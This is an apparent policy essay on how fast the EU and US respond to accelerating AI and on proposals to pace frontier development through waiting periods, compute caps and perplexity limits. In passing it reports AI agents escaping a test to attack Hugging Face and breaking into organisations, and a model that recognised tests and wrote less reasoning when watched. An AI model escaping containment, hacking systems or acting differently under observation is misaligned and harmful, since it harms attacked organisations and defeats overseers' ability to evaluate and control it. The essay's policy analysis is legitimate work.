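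Even a ban may take time to work fully. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. That day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission is accepting comments on its draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, so companies have to obey the ban for at least five weeks before they can read the final guidance.

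### How fast were the EU and the US in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations. The table shows how the EU and the US responded, with months counted from the end of the Hugging Face attack on 13 July.

| Date | Step | Months since the attack |
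|---|---|---|
| 24 August | The EU sends AI developers its first formal requests for information | 1.5 |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump | 2.5 |
| 15 October | Trump's Super Intelligence Force adopts its charter | 3 |
| 6 November | The EU sends OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the incidents | 4 |
| December or January | The EU may open formal proceedings against both | 5 to 6.5 |
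| 31 December | Companies in the US accord are due to hire outside auditors | 5.5 |
| 31 January 2027 | They are due to have minimum standards for internal controls | 6.5 |

The EU could send formal questions within six weeks because it already had a law. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent them three weeks after its enforcement powers began. But asking questions is part of detection, and after four months the EU was still asking how many incidents there had been. The AI Office also prefers to talk to companies before it uses its formal powers. Because nobody has to pass a new law, these powers have removed most of the delay in deciding, but they have done little yet to speed up detection.

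Powers agreed in advance may also fail to cover what happens. The AI Act exempts some research, and these models escaped during tests, so the exemption may apply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the plans who said the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. If a court disagreed, the EU might have to change the law after all.

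The US has moved quickly but made few binding decisions. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. One of its leaders is building a system for companies to warn the government early of hacks and other problems, which could shorten detection from months to days. However, members discussed no new laws or rules at the group's first official meeting, and The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports that Trump has not said what powers it will have. The group may learn about a dangerous model sooner and still be unable to stop it.

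Under the accord, companies are to hire outside auditors about three months after signing (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Illinois's law allows at least 17 months before its audits begin. The accord is therefore faster by more than three doublings of AI capability, but nobody can punish a company that breaks it.

Presidents can also act quickly by executive order. In June 2026 Trump gave agencies 60 days to write a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models to the government. An earlier order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, had required developers of the largest models to report to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that this order has since been revoked, which Trump did in January 2025. Because the next president can cancel an executive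 order as easily as it was issued, it can't support a monitoring system that needs years of comparable data.

### When six months becomes too long

Even a six-month response eventually becomes too long if the doubling time keeps shrinking. On the earlier path, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. A six-month response that begins today on that path spans 1.7 doublings. One that begins in a year spans 2.7, and one that begins in two years spans 6.6, almost as many as the 30-month response would span if today's pace held constant.

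To stay at 1.7 doublings, the government would have to cut its response time to four months by the end of the first year and to two months by the end of the second. It would soon reach a limit, because monthly data take a month to collect, officials need time to check them, and payments take about two weeks to send. Progress can't keep speeding up like this forever, but it could for long enough to make a six-month response useless.

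Support for workers could stay adequate for longer than safety rules could, because firms adopt AI more slowly than its capability grows. For capabilities that are dangerous as soon as a model has them, a government would have to rely more on rules that apply whether or not anyone has detected a change, such as making developers pay for any damage their models cause.

### What could go wrong with automatic responses?

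Automatic responses will sometimes start when they aren't needed. In summer 2024 rising unemployment set off Sahm's trigger, but no recession followed. If her proposed payments had been law, the US would have sent out about $200 billion unnecessarily.

Governments are less likely to act on a false alarm if they wait for a second alarm to confirm the first. If an indicator gives a false alarm in 5% of months, there is a 71% chance of at least one within two years. Requiring two alarms in a row cuts the chance of a false trigger to about 5%, provided that an error in one month doesn't make another more likely in the next. During the extra month, AI capability grows by about a quarter of a doubling. Governments can also start with cheap, reversible steps, such as hiring temporary claims staff, and send large payments only if the indicator keeps rising.

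A badly chosen indicator can also end support too early. The extra unemployment benefits created in 1970 depend partly on whether unemployment has risen. After the 2007–2009 recession, unemployment stayed above 9% for so long that it was no longer rising, and many states were about to lose the extra weeks of benefits. Congress then let them compare current unemployment with a period three years earlier. Using several indicators and setting a fixed date to review them would help, but changing the rule often would bring back some of the delay it was meant to remove.

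Companies that supply the data may influence the result. American aviation regulators had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 Max before its two crashes. An AI company could choose favourable tests or delay reporting a high score that would stop a release. RAND therefore recommends that governments evaluate advanced AI themselves. Evaluators working inside the companies can also check the figures, and whistleblowers can report false ones. These checks work better if false reporting carries a heavy penalty. Orynbayev's idea of keeping officials close to AI companies would make misleading reports easier to spot, but those officials might hope to work for the companies later.

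Governments can also put pressure on the agencies that produce data. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after the bureau sharply reduced its earlier estimates of job growth. If an unemployment figure automatically triggered $210 billion of spending, politicians would have even more reason to interfere with it.

Emergency powers often last longer than the emergency. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the US government new surveillance powers and set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. When a power has an expiry date, lawmakers have to vote to keep it, but they can still choose to do so. Powers to restrict what people or companies do should end unless lawmakers renew them, but a law that only lets companies share warnings should continue unless lawmakers repeal it, because a lapse could do more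 harm than keeping the law too long.

Automatic rules also take decisions away from elected officials. A government elected in 2028 might have to spend money or withdraw a product under a rule its opponents wrote. Experts who choose the indicator may be making a political choice. If they count only people who have lost a job, for example, young people who never found one get no help.

But lawmakers can debate a trigger rule as long as they like before passing it. They may even judge it more fairly because they don't yet know which companies or workers it will affect. A later parliament can still repeal it. For decades, unemployment benefits have followed rules set in advance.

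This defence is weaker when lawmakers can't foresee what will happen. The EU's first draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, so a trigger written at the time would probably have been tied to the wrong systems. Lawmakers could instead let a measure start immediately but end after 90 days unless they vote to keep it. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow by about 70% before the vote. However, a company whose product has been off the market for 90 days may have lost its customers, so even a temporary measure partly settles the outcome before lawmakers vote.

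Some questions, such as who should control very capable AI and how people should share the wealth it creates, are too large for any trigger rule. Citizens may need years to debate them, and faster data or ready-made contracts won't shorten the debate much. If AI is likely to become that capable before the debate is over, a government that wants the debate to come first would have to slow AI development.

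## Could AI development be slowed to give institutions time?

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development so that fewer doublings pass while institutions respond. It would help every slow institution at once. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 to 7.2 months, a regulator or ministry that takes 24 months to respond would face 3.3 doublings in that time instead of 6.7.

A pause stops an activity, such as training larger models, for a fixed time or until someone lifts it. A cap on the rate of progress lets companies continue, but more slowly. A condition lets them go as fast as they like up to an agreed level, but to go further they have to prove something, such as that they can monitor what their models do. This doesn't delay a company that already has the proof, but one that never finds it has to stop there for good. When Sam Altman of OpenAI called for pacing in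 September 2026, he said he meant going more slowly than companies otherwise could, not stopping (Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026)).

### From an employees' letter to a proposed law

In 2023 Elon Musk, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and many others called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign. He now writes that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

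On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

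Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He was convinced because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, having companies in democracies agree on limits, and seeking an agreement with authoritarian countries. Companies may need their governments' help even to agree on limits among themselves, because some coordination between them raises legal problems.

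*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law whose most specific limit is a waiting period. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop more capable models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Researchers would have to use the previous model in the meantime, so each round of using AI to build better AI would take longer.

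The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the US negotiates an international slowdown. If the talks fail, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the US should resume as slowly as it can without losing to China. He thinks it will take many years, not one or two, to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely. He also has more confidence in capping companies' computing power for AI research than in blocking models that lack adequate safeguards, because nobody can yet assess those risks well enough to avoid disputes.

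By a rough calculation, a strict cap that froze the computing power for AI research and training might slow progress to about 45% of its previous pace, lengthening a doubling time of 3.6 months to eight. Effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of three, and under the cap only the algorithms would keep improving. The doubling time would probably become longer still, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. Customers could keep using existing models as before.

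### A speed gauge based on predicting text

A condition or a cap has to be based on something measurable. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in text it has not seen. Developers usually report its logarithm. If that is a natural logarithm, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of 37%.

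| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further major abilities that nobody can name yet |

Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to go below a certain score until safety research reaches a stated milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. The scores come from the first stage of training, so companies could see that they were nearing the limit before turning the model into a product.

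The limit would also be hard to set, because the scores in the table are very close together and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at each score. A different collection of test text could shift a company's score by more than the gap between two limits. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, and Microsoft's head of AI says that different companies' scores are not directly comparable (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*). Step-by-step reasoning also improves what a model can do without improving its perplexity score, so companies that couldn't lower their perplexity could put more effort into reasoning instead.

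Still, perplexity would partly capture gains from using computing power more efficiently, which a compute cap would miss. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains, according to a METR employee quoted by thezvi.

Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on 30 November and proposed that companies agree on standards. They did not say who would check them or what would happen to a company that broke them (Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*). Amodei wants a law rather than an agreement between companies.

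### What an extra year or two would buy

In September Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make AI safer. The table converts that time into doublings, at 3.6 months each, and into work that institutions could finish, based on how long real cases took.

| | One extra year | Two extra years |
|---|---|---|
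| Doublings avoided by a given date | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Time horizon on that date, compared with no delay | a tenth | a hundredth |
| Laws | One amendment like the EU's postponement of its AI Act (8 months) | One law like New York's, from bill to first duties (22 months) |
| New sets of long test tasks, at most of a year each | 1 | 2 |
| Assessments like METR's at Anthropic (11 weeks), done one after another | 4 | 9 |

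Delaying AI development by a year or two would give safety testers a lot of time. Lawmakers would gain less, since the EU needed 39 months just to pass the AI Act. The delay would also only postpone the doublings, which would resume at their old rate once companies returned to their old pace.

A slower pace takes longer than a pause to produce the same gain. If companies work at a fraction f of their normal pace for D months, they gain

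D × (1 − f)

months. At half pace, they would have to hold back for two years to gain one.

Measures that let research continue gain much less time than their length suggests. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long Amodei's measures would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher and of an AI able to do nearly all white-collar work. He assumed that companies would apply the waiting periods throughout the coming acceleration.

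| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

He also estimated that starting one large training run six weeks late would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. These estimates are medians from the model that did not predict Anthropic's acceleration, so they are very uncertain. But unless the agency made the waiting period much longer, Amodei's main speed limit would probably gain far less time than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

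### What companies have held back so far

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have similarly allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without them, according to Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026).

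Both companies have nevertheless held back some work. In August OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Rodriguez reports that the people who then tested GPT-6 Astra couldn't tell whether it was safe. The model recognised about half of the tests as tests, and wrote much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released it anyway. The pause gave the company time to tighten its security, but no tester had the power to extend the pause.

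In late September OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). By late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its work on alignment (making AI behave as people intend). It will also try a 14-day waiting period. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date or can confirm the new one. Anthropic also decides itself which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the waiting period. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had told investors about the delay in its share prospectus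 of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk.

AI companies have kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November, and Google also released one that month. But release dates are a poor measure of the pace of development, because a company can release finished models while slowing work on the next ones. A company can also hold a model back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos from February to June, without slowing research if its own staff can use the model in the meantime.

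### Washington and Beijing

The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. Altman hopes that the safety standards the companies promised to write could use perplexity.

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Congress could still pass a law to slow development by overriding his veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Even if all of them voted for the law, up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

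American voters are more in favor of slowing AI development than their president is. Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Wiblin expects Congress to agree first on narrower measures, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft.

In September the US and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks about advanced AI. The channel could help each government learn of an accident sooner, but it wouldn't slow AI development. An agreement on pace would be much harder to reach. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's first essay an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei wants to combine talks with strict controls on selling advanced chips to China, so Chinese officials have some reason to see pacing as a way to keep China behind.

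### Would rivals just catch up?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Every company may prefer that all of them slow down rather than all race, but each does better by racing whatever the others do. If the others slow down, it can overtake them, and if they race, it has to keep up. An American law can solve this problem between American companies by binding all of them, but it can't bind Chinese companies.

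ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones. If they keep their pace while American companies work at half speed, the gap shrinks by half a month every month and closes after 13 months, during which the Americans gain six and a half months of extra time. If the Americans stopped completely, they would gain the same amount, but the gap would close after six and a half months. Whether a country slows down or stops, it can't gain more time than its lead without falling behind a rival that keeps its pace. For the US, that lead is about 1.8 doublings, well short of Amodei's extra year.

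But ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would slow down too. They progress quickly partly because they copy the leaders, for example by training on the output of American models or adopting methods American companies have proven. Without such help, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

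That is a reasonable case for a modest slowdown by the US alone. The case for a complete stop is weaker, because Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models until they caught up. The US lead is also of little use if spies can steal the models. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already doing so. Better protection against theft would make any slowdown safer.

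ChinaTalk and the AI Futures Project disagree more about how much time safety research needs than about China. If one year is enough, the US might gain most of that time alone, but research that takes many years would require an agreement with China, because no American lead is that long.

### Who would check?

A limit on AI development restrains rivals only if they can check that the others are keeping to it. A cap on the total number of chips would be the easiest to check, because large data centres are hard to hide. A cap on research computing would need inspectors or technical monitoring, because the same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and run research experiments in the afternoon, and it is much harder to see from outside which they are doing.

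Evaluators inside the companies could fill part of this gap, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says companies have not given evaluators the full "employee-like access" they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Verification is harder between countries, since neither government would welcome the other's inspectors in its best laboratories. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, therefore want the US to speed up work on verification technology now, so that governments that don't trust each other could make an agreement later.

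### The sudden catch-up

Chip factories and researchers can keep working while companies pause the training of large models. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so the first training run after a one-year pause could be 3.3 times as large. Effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, normally grows 11-fold a year, so the larger run would recover about half a year of progress. If researchers also kept improving algorithms at the usual rate, it would recover about 95% of the lost year.

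This rough figure is close to Lifland's, since 5% of six weeks is about two days. It assumes that researchers can develop better methods without trying them in large runs, an assumption that would become less realistic the longer the pause lasted. But it shows that a pause has to cover research as well as training, and that even then growth in chips could undo about half of the pause.

A sudden catch-up could also be more dangerous than steady progress. Safety testers learn from each model what to look for in the next one, and after a year's pause the next model might be three doublings ahead of anything they had tested. To prevent this, governments could limit how much larger each training run after a pause can be than the one before. A steady cap avoids the problem, though companies that expected it to end might still stockpile chips.

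### Cures that come later, and mistakes that last

Slowing AI would also delay any benefits it brings. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, some people would die because of a slowdown.

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, far too optimistically, that AI would prevent all of these deaths, so a year's delay would mean 60 million more people die. The delay would still save more lives on average if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks that chance is 10%, and that an extra year of safety research would reduce it to 9%, should therefore accept the delay, but someone who puts it at 0.1% should not, however well researchers use the year. This comparison leaves out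 disasters that kill fewer people, as well as future generations, and counting the latter would favour caution. The result also depends on how much a year of research would achieve, which may be the most uncertain number here.

People would lose less than they might expect from slowing AI development if they haven't yet made full use of existing AI. Firms that adopt AI slowly would lose little at first if the best models stopped improving for a year. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that today's models could drive years of innovation and growth once there are enough data centres to run them. Drug researchers who need abilities that no model has yet would lose more.

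The strongest argument for slowing down is that some mistakes can't be undone. A company that waits needlessly loses money and perhaps its lead, but it can resume training, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous model after thieves have copied it. Delay can also do permanent harm, to patients who die waiting for treatments or to a country that loses its lead for good. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, therefore recommend preparing the means to slow down before deciding whether to use them. They also worry that without preparation, a public backlash could lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

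### Time that nobody uses

In 2023 Amodei's main objection to a pause was that nobody could say what to do with the time. He now says safety researchers could use it to study current models and find better ways to control the next ones. Pachocki's proposal would also stop companies from wasting the time, because they couldn't move on until the research had succeeded. But if the research milestone is vague, companies under pressure may declare it reached too early, and if it proves impossible, the temporary limit becomes permanent.

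Legislatures and ministries have no such milestone. A year's delay won't help unemployed workers if the government spends it arguing about whether AI will eliminate any jobs, and it won't help testers if nobody funds new tests. A delay also helps much less if governments wait until it begins to start work. If a state takes 22 months to put a law like New York's into effect, and introduces the bill only when companies slow down, a year's delay will end ten months before the first duties begin.
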